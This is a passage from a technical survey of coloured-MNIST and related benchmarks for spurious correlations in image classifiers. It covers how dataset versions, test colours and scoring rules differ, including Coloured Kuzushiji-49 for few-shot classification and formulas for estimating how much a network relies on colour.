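On coloured strokes, PGI performs about as well as DebiAN. When Li and colleagues average the accuracy on aligned and conflicting images, PGI comes first of the five methods at shares of 0.5% and 2%. On coloured backgrounds, PGI comes last at 2% and 5%, below ordinary training, but beats ordinary training at the two smaller shares. DebiAN's accuracy on conflicting images falls by at most four points when the colour moves to the background.

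Li and colleagues suspect that PGI is too sensitive to its settings, such as the weight of the penalty. If so, retuning might restore its performance on backgrounds, and the poor result would be due more to keeping the settings fixed than to PGI itself. Either way, a ranking on one version is weak evidence about the other, so a builder who wants to recommend a method should test it on both.

### Generators with an adjustable cue

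In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) present SpuCoMNIST, a generator with an adjustable colour cue. It puts a coloured patch behind the digit, and the user sets the patch's size, called the magnitude of the cue. The user can also set the cue's variance, which changes how large an area of the image the coloured pixels are selected from, but not how many there are. Other settings control the number of classes, group sizes, and noise in the labels or digits.

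For their experiments, Joshi and colleagues merged consecutive digits into five classes and linked each class to one of five colours in 99.5% of its images. With 60,000 training images, that leaves about 60 conflicting images per class. They report the average accuracy and the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and colour where the model does worst. Ordinary training of a LeNet network gave the following results:

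| Cue setting | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Medium patch | 66.0% | 89.9% |
| Small patch | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Low variance | 44.6% | 99.8% |
| Medium variance | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| High variance | 86.4% | 95.1% |

The link between colour and class is equally strong in all six rows, yet worst-group accuracy ranges from 0% to 97%. With the large patch, average accuracy equals the share of aligned images, which is what a network that uses only colour would score if the test set had the same mix of images as the training set. Shrinking the patch was enough to make the network learn the shapes, which supports the idea that coloured backgrounds are a strong cue partly because they are large.

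The large patch also makes it harder to study other factors. Joshi and colleagues used it when they added noise to the labels or to the digits, and ordinary training scored 0% in the worst group at every noise level. Because the score could not fall any further, these results cannot show whether noise makes the problem worse. A medium patch would be a better starting point for that question.

A generator based on Fashion-MNIST adjusts the tint instead of the area. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, split the ten kinds of clothing into two classes. T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses and coats form one class, and sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots the other. They copy each gray image I into three channels and multiply each channel by a random number:

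(R, G, B) = (r · I, g · I, b · I)

The green and blue multipliers for both classes, and the red multiplier for the second class, come from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.03. The red multiplier for the first class has an adjustable mean, μ_R, which increases from 0.50 (no tint) to 0.85 in steps of 0.05.

The steps give cues of very different strengths. If the red multiplier varies as much as the others, comparing red with the average of green and blue identifies the class about 75% of the time at μ_R = 0.55 and about 98% of the time at 0.65. Beyond 0.70, colour predicts the class almost perfectly, and further steps only make the colour more visible. Finer steps below 0.70 are therefore better for varying the strength of the link between colour and class.

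In this experiment, accuracy rises with the tint. A small convolutional network scored 93.7% without the tint, 97.5% at μ_R = 0.60 and 100% at 0.80 and above. Wadduwage and colleagues treat colour as the signal the network is meant to find, and the test images follow the same colour rule as the training images. To check whether the accuracy is specific to the chosen split, they retrain the network on other splits of the ten kinds of clothing into two classes of five (252 are possible). Without the tint, about 41% of the splits gave accuracy at least as high as the chosen split, compared with 0.4% at the strongest tint.

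A score of 100% on this dataset is therefore not evidence that a network ignores colour. Measuring reliance on a spurious cue with the same generator would require another test set in which the tint is absent or belongs to the other class.

### Datasets that share a name

Other names are nearly as ambiguous as Colored MNIST. Bahng and colleagues call their version Biased MNIST, and *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) uses the same name and the same four values of ρ. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the results of Bahng and colleagues under the name Colored MNIST. Li and colleagues also mention a different dataset called Biased MNIST, which has seven cues at once.

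The table lists the main datasets called Colored MNIST. The last column gives the approximate score of a network that follows only colour.

| Version | Classes | Coloured part | Link in training | Test images | Colour-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 10 | stroke | variance of 0.02 to 0.05 around the class colour | random class colours | 10% |
| Li and Vasconcelos | 10 | stroke | spread of colours within each class | original grayscale digits | 10% |
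| Arjovsky and colleagues | 2 | stroke | colour matches the noisy label for 80% and 90% of images | reversed colours | 10% |
| Bahng and colleagues | 10 | background | 0.1% to 1% conflicting | random colours | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | 10 | stroke | 0.5% to 5% conflicting | colours not linked to the digit | 10% |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | stroke or background | 0.5% to 5% conflicting | aligned and conflicting images, weighted equally | 50% |

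Anyone comparing results from two papers should first check the number of classes, the label noise, which part of the image is coloured and the number of conflicting training images. That last number is needed because two datasets with the same percentage of conflicting images can differ in training set size or in how the program picks colours.

The term "unbiased accuracy" also needs care because papers define it differently. Bahng and colleagues use it for accuracy on randomly coloured images, of which about 10% are aligned, while Li and colleagues use it for the plain average of the accuracies on aligned and conflicting images. A network trained in the ordinary way on images with coloured backgrounds, 0.5% of them conflicting, scores 51.0% by Li and colleagues' definition but would score 11.8% by Bahng and colleagues' definition.

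Finally, the results for ordinary training should agree. If two papers describe the same recipe but report very different accuracies for ordinary training, such as 11.8% and 72.1% for coloured backgrounds at a 0.5% share, then their networks or training methods differ, and the scores they report for other methods cannot be compared directly.

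## Colouring Kuzushiji-49 for few-shot classification

In all the versions of coloured MNIST, the network meets the same classes at test as in training. Coloured Kuzushiji-49 changes both the classes and the colours. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualizing Meta-Learning via Learning to Decompose*, built it to test few-shot classification, in which a network has to recognise new classes from very few labelled images. (The Ye who led this work is not the one who led the 2024 survey on spurious correlations.)

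A few-shot task has a support set, which contains a few labelled images of each class, and a query set, which contains more images of the same classes for the network to classify. Ye and colleagues use five-way one-shot tasks, in which the support set has one image of each of five characters and random guessing is right 20% of the time. The network is first trained on many tasks of this form, made from a separate pool of classes. The class numbers change from task to task, so the network learns a way of comparing images instead of a fixed list of answers.

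A common way to do this is to have the network φ turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and to measure distances d between embeddings. With one labelled image xᵢ per class, the probability that a new image x belongs to class i is

P(i | x) = exp(−d(φ(x), φ(xᵢ))) / Σⱼ exp(−d(φ(x), φ(xⱼ)))

so the nearest labelled image determines the answer. Practice adjusts φ until images of the same class lie close together. If colour helps with that, the embedding will probably come to depend on colour.

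### Choosing the classes and colours

Clanuwat and colleagues suggested few-shot learning as a use for their Kuzushiji datasets, and 49 classes are enough to divide into two pools. Ye and colleagues choose 30 classes at random for practice and keep the other 19 for the test. They give each class three candidate colours, whose red, green and blue values, on a scale from 0 to 1, lie between 0 and 0.5 for the practice classes and between 0.5 and 1 for the test classes. To colour an image, they pick one of its class's three colours and add random noise. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of either 0.001 or 0.1.

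The test colours are therefore brighter as well as new. If the values are spread evenly over their ranges, the average is 0.25 during practice and 0.75 at test. Some errors may come from this change in brightness rather than from a link between colour and class. Comparing the two noise levels largely avoids the problem, because both use the same brightness ranges.

Ye and colleagues state that there are 1,000 images per class but not how they arrived at that number. In the class counts of Clanuwat and colleagues, three characters have fewer: the modern "e" with 903 images, and the obsolete characters for "i" and "e" with 485 and 456. The figure of 1,000 may apply only to the 19 test classes. A random split puts all three rare characters in the practice pool with a probability of

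(30 × 29 × 28) / (49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 22%

In any other split, at least one test class either has fewer than 1,000 images or contains repeats. The number can't come from the official test part of Kuzushiji-49 either, because that has 1,000 images of each common character but fewer of at least 17 others. The uncertainty probably has little effect on the scores, since a one-shot task needs only a few images from each class, but anyone who rebuilds the dataset should still record the actual counts.

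### DrawClass and DrawTask

Ye and colleagues have two plans for choosing among a class's three colours:

- **DrawClass** picks a colour separately for every image. Two images of the same character in one task can therefore have different colours.
- **DrawTask** picks one colour per class for the whole task. The labelled image and all query images of a character then match in colour, apart from the noise, and the colour changes only from one task to the next.

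The difference matters a great deal for what a score means. Suppose that the candidate colours are random, the noise is negligible, and a network compares images by colour alone. Under DrawClass, a query image has the same colour as the labelled image of its class one third of the time, and the network then gets it right. Otherwise its colour is unrelated to all five labelled images, and the network is right one time in five. The expected accuracy is

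1/3 + 2/3 × 1/5 ≈ 47%

The same network would score close to 100% under DrawTask, because colour identifies the class within every task. A high score on DrawTask with little noise is therefore no evidence that a network ignores colour.

This worked example, with invented colours and shape distances, shows how colour causes an error under DrawClass. The new image is a "ki" in the colour (0.60, 0.85, 0.70), but the labelled "ki" has another of that class's colours. The last two columns give the weighted average of the colour and shape distances, with a colour weight of one half in the first and four fifths in the second.

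| Labelled image | Its colour | Colour distance | Shape distance | Half colour | Four fifths colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ki | (0.90, 0.55, 0.60) | 0.44 | 0.10 | **0.27** | 0.37 |
| su | (0.55, 0.90, 0.65) | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.34 | **0.19** |
| no | (0.60, 0.60, 0.95) | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| ha | (0.95, 0.90, 0.55) | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| mo | (0.75, 0.70, 0.75) | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

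The colour distance to "su", for example, is √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.09. The correct character, "ki", is the farthest of the five in colour. A network that gives colour 50% of the weight still classifies the new image as "ki", but one that gives it 80% classifies the image as "su", and the prediction changes at about 59%. Under DrawTask, the new image would have nearly the same colour as the labelled "ki", and both networks would classify it correctly.

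### Why noise has opposite effects

Ye and colleagues note that DrawClass is harder with little noise and DrawTask is harder with more, but they do not explain why. For DrawClass, the reason is probably that a network can learn to rely on colour in the practice tasks. The 30 practice classes have 90 candidate colours, three for each class. With a standard deviation of 0.001, these colours vary so little that a network could learn which three belong to each class and solve the practice tasks without using the shapes. This would not help at test, where every colour is new.

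Noise of 0.1 makes this strategy much less effective. If the 90 colours are random, each is typically only about 0.07 from its nearest neighbour, so the colours of different classes overlap heavily and the network has to learn the shapes. This explanation assumes that Ye and colleagues used the same noise level in training and testing, as their description suggests.

In DrawTask, by contrast, matching colours is a sound strategy during both practice and testing. The rule "same colour, same class" applies to new colours as well as old ones, although noise makes it less reliable. If the noise applies to each channel separately, two images that start from the same colour end up about 0.002 apart at the lower noise level and about 0.24 apart at the higher one. The labelled "ki" and "mo" in the example are 0.26 apart, so at the higher level a network that relied on colour would often confuse them.

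### Results

The 2023 revision of the paper compares four methods. ProtoNet compares a new image's embedding with the average embedding of each class's labelled images, or with the embedding of the single labelled image in a one-shot task. MetaOptNet fits a linear classifier to the embeddings of the labelled images. MuMoMAML adapts the network's starting weights to the task before training briefly on the labelled images. LeadNet is the method that Ye and colleagues propose. All use a small network with four convolutional layers, except MuMoMAML, which uses a more complicated one. The table gives the mean accuracy over 1,000 test tasks with its 95% confidence interval.

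| Method | DrawClass, noise 0.001 | DrawClass, noise 0.1 | DrawTask, noise 0.001 | DrawTask, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 77.13 ± 0.85% | 94.26 ± 0.43% | 94.87 ± 0.51% | 92.34 ± 0.61% |
| MuMoMAML | 77.14 ± 0.83% | 93.34 ± 0.42% | 97.64 ± 0.33% | 94.26 ± 0.34% |
| MetaOptNet | 79.62 ± 0.83% | 90.28 ± 0.59% | 98.80 ± 0.27% | 98.53 ± 0.28% |
| LeadNet | 84.43 ± 0.79% | 97.32 ± 0.27% | 99.76 ± 0.10% | 99.60 ± 0.16% |

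The most informative column is DrawClass with little noise. All four methods score well above the 47% expected from colour alone, so they all make considerable use of shape. But ProtoNet scores 17 points lower with little noise than with more, although the characters are just as hard to read. It reaches 94.26% with more noise, so the network can learn the shapes, and colour is the most likely cause of the difference. A grayscale result for the same network would have settled whether it is, but Ye and colleagues do not report one.

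LeadNet has the best score in every column. At the lower noise level under DrawClass, it makes about a third fewer errors than ProtoNet. But its accuracy is also 13 points lower there than at the higher noise level, so Ye and colleagues' conclusion that it removes the disturbing colours is too strong. MetaOptNet loses the least accuracy, 11 points, but mainly because it does worse than the others at the higher noise level.

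The DrawTask scores are harder to interpret. LeadNet's 99.76%, for example, could come from recognising the characters, matching their colours or both. Noise has little effect on LeadNet and MetaOptNet, which suggests that neither depends much on exact colour matches, but it lowers ProtoNet's score by 2.5 points and MuMoMAML's by 3.4. At the higher noise level, ProtoNet does slightly worse under DrawTask than under DrawClass, although colour is a better guide to the class under DrawTask. Perhaps ProtoNet learns less about shape when colour is useful in every practice task.

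The confidence intervals cover only the variation between test tasks. Another training run, or another random choice of classes and colours, could change the scores by more than these intervals. Scores also vary widely between tasks. For ProtoNet under DrawClass with little noise, an interval of ±0.85 points over 1,000 tasks implies a standard deviation of about 14 points, so an average over a few dozen tasks would be unreliable.

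### How LeadNet separates colour from character

LeadNet is based on the idea that two images can be similar in one respect and different in another. Red boots resemble yellow boots in kind and red sandals in colour, and a single measure of distance has to compromise between these similarities. LeadNet therefore passes the embedding from one shared network through several projections, each with its own space for measuring distances. Images of the same character might lie close together in one space, and images of the same colour in another.

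For each task, a further part of the network compares the labelled images with one another and gives each space c a weight v_c. The prediction combines the spaces:

P(i | x) = Σ_c v_c · P_c(i | x)

where P_c is the prediction from distances in space c. Nobody tells the network which space should represent colour. During practice it adjusts the projections and weights together, so as to classify the query images correctly. Under DrawClass this should favour spaces in which colour matters little, but only if colour is an unreliable guide in the practice tasks. With little noise it is quite reliable there, which may be why LeadNet still loses accuracy.

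Ye and colleagues also tested whether the method can tell colour from shape. They coloured MNIST digits in six random colours and labelled each training image by either its digit or its colour, without indicating which. A variant of LeadNet identified 95.39% of the colours and 70.89% of the digits, compared with 45.87% and 49.25% for an ordinary classifier with 16 possible answers. The variant therefore largely separates colour from shape, but it recognises digits far less accurately than colours.

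LeadNet's advantage over ProtoNet on photographs varied by dataset. In one-shot tasks on shoe photographs, where the labels might refer to material in one task and heel height in another, LeadNet scored 39.19% and ProtoNet 38.19%. On three standard few-shot datasets, LeadNet led by about 7 to 11 points.

### What the test measures, and how to make it stricter

A network fails on two-colour MNIST because it has learned to associate red and green with particular labels. It cannot have learned such associations for the test characters in Coloured Kuzushiji-49, because it has never seen those characters. An error like the one with "ki" and "su" therefore comes from how the network compares images. The test measures whether this learned comparison relies on colour, which is a more general kind of reliance than remembering particular colours.

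DrawClass is a fairly mild test of this. A third of the query images keep the colour of the labelled image, and the others match the colour of a wrong class only by chance. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, choose their query images more strictly. If the labelled vases are blue and the labelled bowls green, they look for a green vase, which a network that relies on colour is likely to call a bowl. They found this more effective than choosing any vase that is not blue. Such photographs may be scarce, but the builder can draw each Kuzushiji query image in the colour of another class's labelled image. A network that used only colour would then score about 0% instead of 47%.

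Zheng and colleagues also use a stricter score, the accuracy on the worst-classified class in each task, averaged over all tasks. This would suit DrawClass well. If two characters in a task happen to have similar colours, the network may misclassify most images of one and still do well on the other four, and the ordinary average hides much of that failure.

Coloured Kuzushiji-49 seems to have had little or no later use. A catalogue entry of December 2024, *Colored-Kuzushiji* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), describes it in one sentence as a dataset for few-shot classification, and published results from other groups are hard to find. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote in *MetaCoCo* that they knew of no unified benchmark for spurious cues in few-shot classification, so they built their own from 175,637 photographs of 100 classes against backgrounds such as snow or autumn leaves. They rejected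 the usual coloured digits because these have too few classes to divide between training and testing, a problem that Kuzushiji-49 avoids with its 49 characters. The scores of the four methods are thus still the only ones available for comparison on Coloured Kuzushiji-49, and a new user should rerun at least ProtoNet before comparing new results with them.

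## Choosing the test colours and the score

Arjovsky and colleagues test only on reversed colours, and Coloured Kuzushiji-49 has only test colours that are absent from training. The choice matters because the same network can do well on one kind of test colour and badly on another. The table lists five kinds, with the approximate score of a network that uses colour alone. For all five, a network that uses only shape and recognises every digit should score 75% on two-colour MNIST and 100% on ten-colour MNIST.

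| Test colours | What the score measures | Colour only, two-colour MNIST | Colour only, ten-colour MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same link as in training | performance if nothing changes | 85% | the share of bias-aligned images |
| Random | performance when colour carries no information | 50% | 10% |
| Reversed | how far colour leads to wrong answers | 10% | 0% |
| Unseen | performance on new colours | about 50% | about 10% |
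| Plain grayscale | recognition of shape without colour | about 50% | about 10% |

A test set that keeps the training link between colour and label cannot by itself reveal reliance on colour, but it provides a baseline for the other scores. It has to consist of new images, because a network may have memorized the training images.

Random and reversed colours are easy to confuse when there are ten classes. Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, trained networks on digits that always had the colour of their class. They describe their main test colours as independent of the digit, yet a network trained in the ordinary way scored 0.00% on coloured backgrounds. It would have scored about 10% if the colours were random, so the test set almost certainly contained only bias-conflicting images.

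Darlow and colleagues also tested on the original grayscale digits. Their method alters the training images until a simple classifier can no longer tell the classes apart, which removes the easiest cue. A network trained this way scored 98.82% on digits with coloured backgrounds and 95.35% on grayscale digits. When they coloured the strokes instead, the two scores were 98.86% and 98.34%. The larger drop in the background version may come from the black background, which was absent from that network's training images but is already present in stroke-coloured digits.

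Reversal is less clear-cut with ten colours than with two, because there are 1,334,961 ways to reassign ten colours so that no digit keeps its own. Some reassignments are milder tests than others because they swap similar shades. Averaging over several makes the result depend less on any single choice.

### Reassigned colours and new colours

In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues tested the same networks on three sets of colours. They used only the digits 5, 6 and 9 and gave each digit two colours in training. Each "colour" was a list of 50 numbers instead of the usual three. The digits kept their training colours in one test set, had two new colours each in another, and had each other's training colours in the third.

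Their training method penalizes a network for encoding more about the colour than the label already implies. The results depended heavily on the images they used for model selection:

| Test colours | Model selected on training colours | Model selected on unseen colours |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 100% | 96.01% |
| Unseen | 79.77% | 96.39% |
| Reassigned | 34.31% | 95.93% |

The model selected on training colours looks fairly robust on unseen colours but fails on reassigned ones, probably because it associates each reassigned colour with a particular wrong digit and may not associate an unseen colour with any digit. Its accuracy on reassigned colours was 34.31%, and it probably followed shape on about a third of those images and colour on the rest. Guessing among three digits would give a similar accuracy of 33%, but this explanation is less likely because the model did much better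 on unseen colours.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether the network is guessing or using a mixture of colour and shape. The builder can also count how often the network chooses the class that normally has the test colour. That would happen about a third of the time if it were guessing, and about two thirds of the time if it were using the mixture.

Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, made this count for backgrounds. His bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology places MNIST digits as black silhouettes on small colour photographs. Each digit class has its own N photographs in training, so the photograph alone identifies the digit. One test set reshuffles the same photographs among the classes, and another uses new ones. Hidayat compared single LeNet networks with ensembles of eight, which average the predictions of eight separately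 trained networks. With four photographs per class, the accuracies were as follows:

| Test backgrounds | One network | Ensemble of eight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | 37.5% | 42.1% | 4.6 points |
| Unseen | 45.7% | 67.6% | 21.9 points |

The ensemble was still wrong more than half the time on reshuffled backgrounds, although testing only on unseen backgrounds would have suggested a large gain in robustness. A LeNet trained on digits without backgrounds scored about 94%, so the silhouettes do not explain the ensemble's errors.

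With eight photographs per class, the ensemble raised accuracy on reshuffled backgrounds from 71.3% to 88.4%, and the share of answers that matched the background's class fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. The ensemble's two figures add up to 104.7%, so some images must have kept a background from their own class. A random shuffle would do this to about one image in ten. If the shuffle was random, a classifier that always identified the shape correctly would still match the background's class about 10% of the time, so 16.3% overstates the ensemble's reliance on the background.

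Hidayat notes that a network may use the background without giving the background's class as its answer, and the count misses such cases. He also warns that unseen photographs both remove the misleading cue and add unfamiliar scenery. To help separate these effects, the builder can train the same network on randomly assigned colours or backgrounds as a control and test it on the unseen ones. Any loss in accuracy then comes from their novelty.

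### Four ways of scoring

Let a be the accuracy on bias-aligned images, b the accuracy on bias-conflicting images, and p the share of aligned images in the test set. In two-colour MNIST, an image counts as aligned if its colour matches its final label. The average accuracy is

A(p) = p · a + (1 − p) · b

The score can change greatly with p, as the two definitions of "unbiased accuracy" show. An average score therefore means little unless the paper also gives the mix of test images.

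Accuracy on bias-conflicting images is simply b, which does not depend on the mix. A low b can have two causes, reliance on colour or poor recognition of shapes. The gap between two test sets removes part of this ambiguity:

A(p₁) − A(p₂) = (p₁ − p₂) · (a − b)

The gap grows with p₁ − p₂, the difference between the two test sets, so gaps from different papers are comparable only after dividing each by that difference. A small gap alone does not show that a network performs well, since a network that guesses has a gap of zero.

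Worst-group accuracy shows failures that b can miss, for instance when red misleads a network but green does not. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) uses the four combinations of label and colour in a two-colour test as the groups.

Average and worst-group accuracy can lead to opposite conclusions. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports both for a coloured MNIST. With a 99% spurious link in training, ERM averaged 50.7% and group DRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the largest error, averaged 50.3%, but their worst-group accuracies were 8.5% and 38.7%. With a 90% link, ERM averaged only 31.9%, with 7.8% in the worst group. The average alone would therefore suggest that a stronger spurious link makes ERM more robust.

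With ten classes and ten colours there are 100 groups, and chance affects the lowest group accuracy more. If 10,000 test digits are coloured at random, each group has about 100 images. Even if the true accuracy were 90% in every group, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 82%. The builder can reduce this error by showing every test digit in all ten colours, which gives about 1,000 images per group.

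### Estimating how often a network follows colour

Suppose that a network follows colour on a random share q of the images in two-colour MNIST and follows shape, without mistakes, on the rest. Its accuracy on reversed colours is then

R = 0.10 · q + 0.75 · (1 − q)

The 17.1% that Arjovsky and colleagues measured for ERM gives

q = (0.75 − 0.171) / 0.65 ≈ 0.89

This agrees with the earlier estimate of about 11% for shape. The same q predicts a training accuracy of 0.85 × 0.89 + 0.75 × 0.11 ≈ 84%, less than the measured 87.4%, which memorization probably raised. The estimate is also rough because a real network does not switch between the cues at random, and may use colour mainly when a digit is hard to read.

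Weak shape recognition lowers the score as well. This hardly matters near the bottom of the scale. If shape gave the right label only 60% of the time instead of 75%, a score of 17.1% would still mean a q of about 0.86. Higher up, it matters a great deal. A score of 65% could come from a network that recognises every digit but follows colour on 15% of the images, or from one that ignores colour and puts 20% of the digits in the wrong class. A second test set distinguishes them:

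| Network | Reversed colours | New images with the training link | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on shape, follows colour on 15% of images | 65% | 77% | 75% |
| Ignores colour, misreads 20% of digits | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Let T be the accuracy on new images with the average training link of 85%, and s the accuracy when the network follows shape. Then

T = 0.85 · q + s · (1 − q)

R = 0.10 · q + s · (1 − q)

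Subtracting one equation from the other removes s:

q = (T − R) / 0.75

Accuracy on the training images cannot be used in place of T, because ERM's 87.4% would give q ≈ 0.94 and therefore s ≈ 123%, which is impossible.

The second test set can instead be grayscale digits, which give a direct estimate of s. The ERM networks of Ramé and colleagues scored 14.0% on reversed colours and 71.0% on grayscale, so q = (0.71 − 0.14) / (0.71 − 0.10) ≈ 0.93. If a network does worse on grayscale digits because they differ from its training images, the estimate of s is too low, and so is q.

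Weak shape recognition accounts for more of the error in some published results. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) describes a two-colour test with correct labels, in which colour matches the label for 85% of the training images and 15% of the test images. An ordinarily trained network scored 82.81% on the test colours and 91.24% on grayscale. Removing the colour therefore recovers only about 8 of the roughly 17 points by which the first score falls short of 100%. The corresponding q is 0.11.

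The size of the training set can have a similar effect. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ERM scored 69.0% on shifted colours after training on 500 images and 90.0% after 2,000. A network restricted to grayscale images improved from 82.0% to 93.0%, so about half of ERM's 21-point gain matches an improvement that has nothing to do with colour. The rest reflects a smaller disadvantage from using colour, as ERM's gap to the grayscale network fell from 13 points to 3.

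For a score above 75% on reversed colours, the formula gives a negative q, because the network is using colour in the reversed direction. If it does this on a share t of the images and follows shape perfectly on the rest, it scores

0.90 · t + 0.75 · (1 − t) = 0.75 + 0.15 · t

on reversed colours and 0.75 − 0.60 · t on images with the training link. A score of 78% implies t = 0.2 and only 63% with the training link, so the gain of 3 points comes with a loss of 12 elsewhere. A very small excess can be luck, because the sampling error with 10,000 test images is about 0.4 points.

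### Testing over a range of link strengths

Some researchers test at several strengths of the link between colour and label instead of one or two. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, trained networks on two-colour digits with a 98% link and correct labels. He then coloured the test digits six times, with links of 98%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and repeated the whole experiment 100 times. The unadjusted networks' accuracy fell steadily as the link weakened and reversed. His method, which subtracts the estimated effect of colour from the learned features, kept accuracy high throughout, but did slightly worse than no adjustment at 98% because colour was useful there.

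Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, used 21 link strengths, from a perfect match between colour and class to a perfect mismatch. They trained at one strength near the matching end. Their score was the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random digit from 5 to 9 above a random digit from 0 to 4. The curves had three shapes:

- ERM became steadily worse as the test link moved away from the training link.
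- Methods designed to ignore colour gave nearly flat curves.
- Networks that adapted to the test data gave a U-shaped curve. They did best when the link was strong in either direction, and no better than the flat curves when colour and class were unrelated.

For a network that does not adapt, using 21 test sets instead of two adds little information about accuracy. Sun and colleagues note that the error within each combination of label and colour stays the same when only the link between them changes. A(p) is therefore a straight line, which two well-separated points determine. The AUC can curve because it compares images from different groups. With ten colours, the builder also has to decide which wrong colours each digit gets, so there is no single line for accuracy.

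A network that adapts does need the full range. Sun and colleagues argue that discarding colour wastes information if the network can learn what colour indicates in the new data. They compare this with medical diagnosis, where a doctor should take the population into account because a positive test result is stronger evidence of a disease when the disease is common.

Their method trains a network to estimate the probability of each combination of label y and colour z. At test time it corrects these estimates for the new mix:

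P_test(y, z | x) ∝ P_train(y, z | x) · P_test(y, z) / P_train(y, z)

The new mix P_test(y, z) is unknown, so the method starts from the training mix and estimates the combination of y and z for each image in an unlabelled batch. It averages these estimates to update the mix, then repeats both steps until the mix settles. Sun and colleagues used batches of 64 and 512 images, and the larger batches gave results closer to those obtained with the true mix.

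The green 7 in two-colour MNIST shows what this correction can do. Under the pooled training link, its odds in favour of label 1 are 0.53. With reversed colours they become

(0.75/0.25) × (0.90/0.10) = 27

which is a probability of 96%. A red 7 now has odds of only 3 × (0.10/0.90) ≈ 0.33, so the best guess for it is label 0. Following the new meaning of colour in this way gives an accuracy of 90%.

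In general, the best possible accuracy when colour matches the label on a share p of the test images is

max(p, 1 − p, 0.75)

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) gives the same turning points, at colour-flip probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) scores each method by how far its accuracy falls below the best possible in each test environment. By this measure, a perfect shape-only network is 15 points below the best possible accuracy when the colours are reversed.

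The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls 75% the best possible result on coloured MNIST. That is correct for a fixed predictor that has to work whichever way colour is linked to the label, but not for one that can adapt. The thesis also treats an average of 68.5% over three environments as close to perfect. Scores of 75%, 75% and 55.5% would give the same average, so readers need the score for each environment.

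Two other studies also let the network adapt. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) first learns a stable predictor and then uses colour in the test data without labels, achieving nearly the best possible gain. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) instead fine-tunes the network for 20 steps on the test environment. A score above 75% is legitimate in such studies, but it is not comparable with that of a network trained without the test colours.

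Adaptation can also lower accuracy in some groups, which average accuracy can hide. Sun and colleagues tested it on photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and sex as the cue. Accuracy rose in two of the four groups and fell in the other two, dropping from 84.7% to 51.3% in the worst group. The method also needs colour labels in training and a batch of test images that share one link, and it assumes that images with the same label and colour look alike in training and test. Sun and colleagues add that some uses of a cue may be unacceptable even if they improve accuracy, for example when the cue is a protected characteristic.

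### The worst case over all compatible domains

A network that follows colour does badly when colour matches the label in 10% of test images, and worse when it matches in none. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) look for the worst case among all test domains that fit the training data and a causal diagram. For coloured MNIST, the diagram lets only the colour-assignment rule change. The digits, the labelling and the way colour appears in the image stay the same.

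Let E(y, c) be the error on images with label y and colour c. The error in a new domain is

Σ_y P(y) · Σ_c P_new(c | y) · E(y, c)

and only P_new(c | y) is free to vary. Jalaldoust and colleagues train one network to generate coloured digits and another to choose the colours, and adjust the second until the classifier's error is as large as possible. The worst-case errors were about 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for group DRO, 0.65 for IRM and 0.25 for a network trained on grayscale digits. By this measure, the first three do worse than guessing.

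A builder who can recolour the test digits does not need this search. The expression is largest when every image has the colour on which the network does worst for that label, so the worst-case error is

Σ_y P(y) · max_c E(y, c)

The builder can show each test digit in both colours, measure the error for each of the four combinations of label and colour, and calculate the score from them. This score resembles worst-group error, except that it averages over the labels. The search is more useful when nobody can produce the missing combinations, or when the diagram allows more complicated changes.

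The 0.65 for IRM is probably not typical of the method. Ahuja and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67.2% for IRM with a 10% link. Even if that network was right on every image whose colour matched the label, it must have been right on at least

(0.672 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 64%

of the others. With completely reversed colours its error would therefore be at most about 36%. The network that Jalaldoust and colleagues trained must have relied on colour much more, perhaps because of its settings.

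The worst case also depends on what the diagram allows to vary. The set of compatible domains includes red and green digits with any link between colour and label, but not blue digits. A low worst-case error therefore does not guarantee low error on unseen colours, which still need their own test set.

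## Finding out why a network follows the colour

A low score on reversed colours shows that a network follows colour, but not why. Colour may predict the training labels better than shape does, as in two-colour MNIST, or it may be easier to learn even though it predicts them no better than shape, or even slightly worse. The builder can remove the first kind of reliance by changing the label noise. The second kind can occur wherever an easy cue accompanies a hard one.

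Comparing a network with the best predictor on the training data helps to separate these causes, because that predictor uses each cue exactly as much as its predictive power justifies. In two-colour MNIST the best predictor follows colour, so a network's reliance on colour there needs no further explanation. In ten-colour MNIST with some bias-conflicting images, the best predictor follows shape, so a network that follows colour against shape is relying on colour more than the training data justify.

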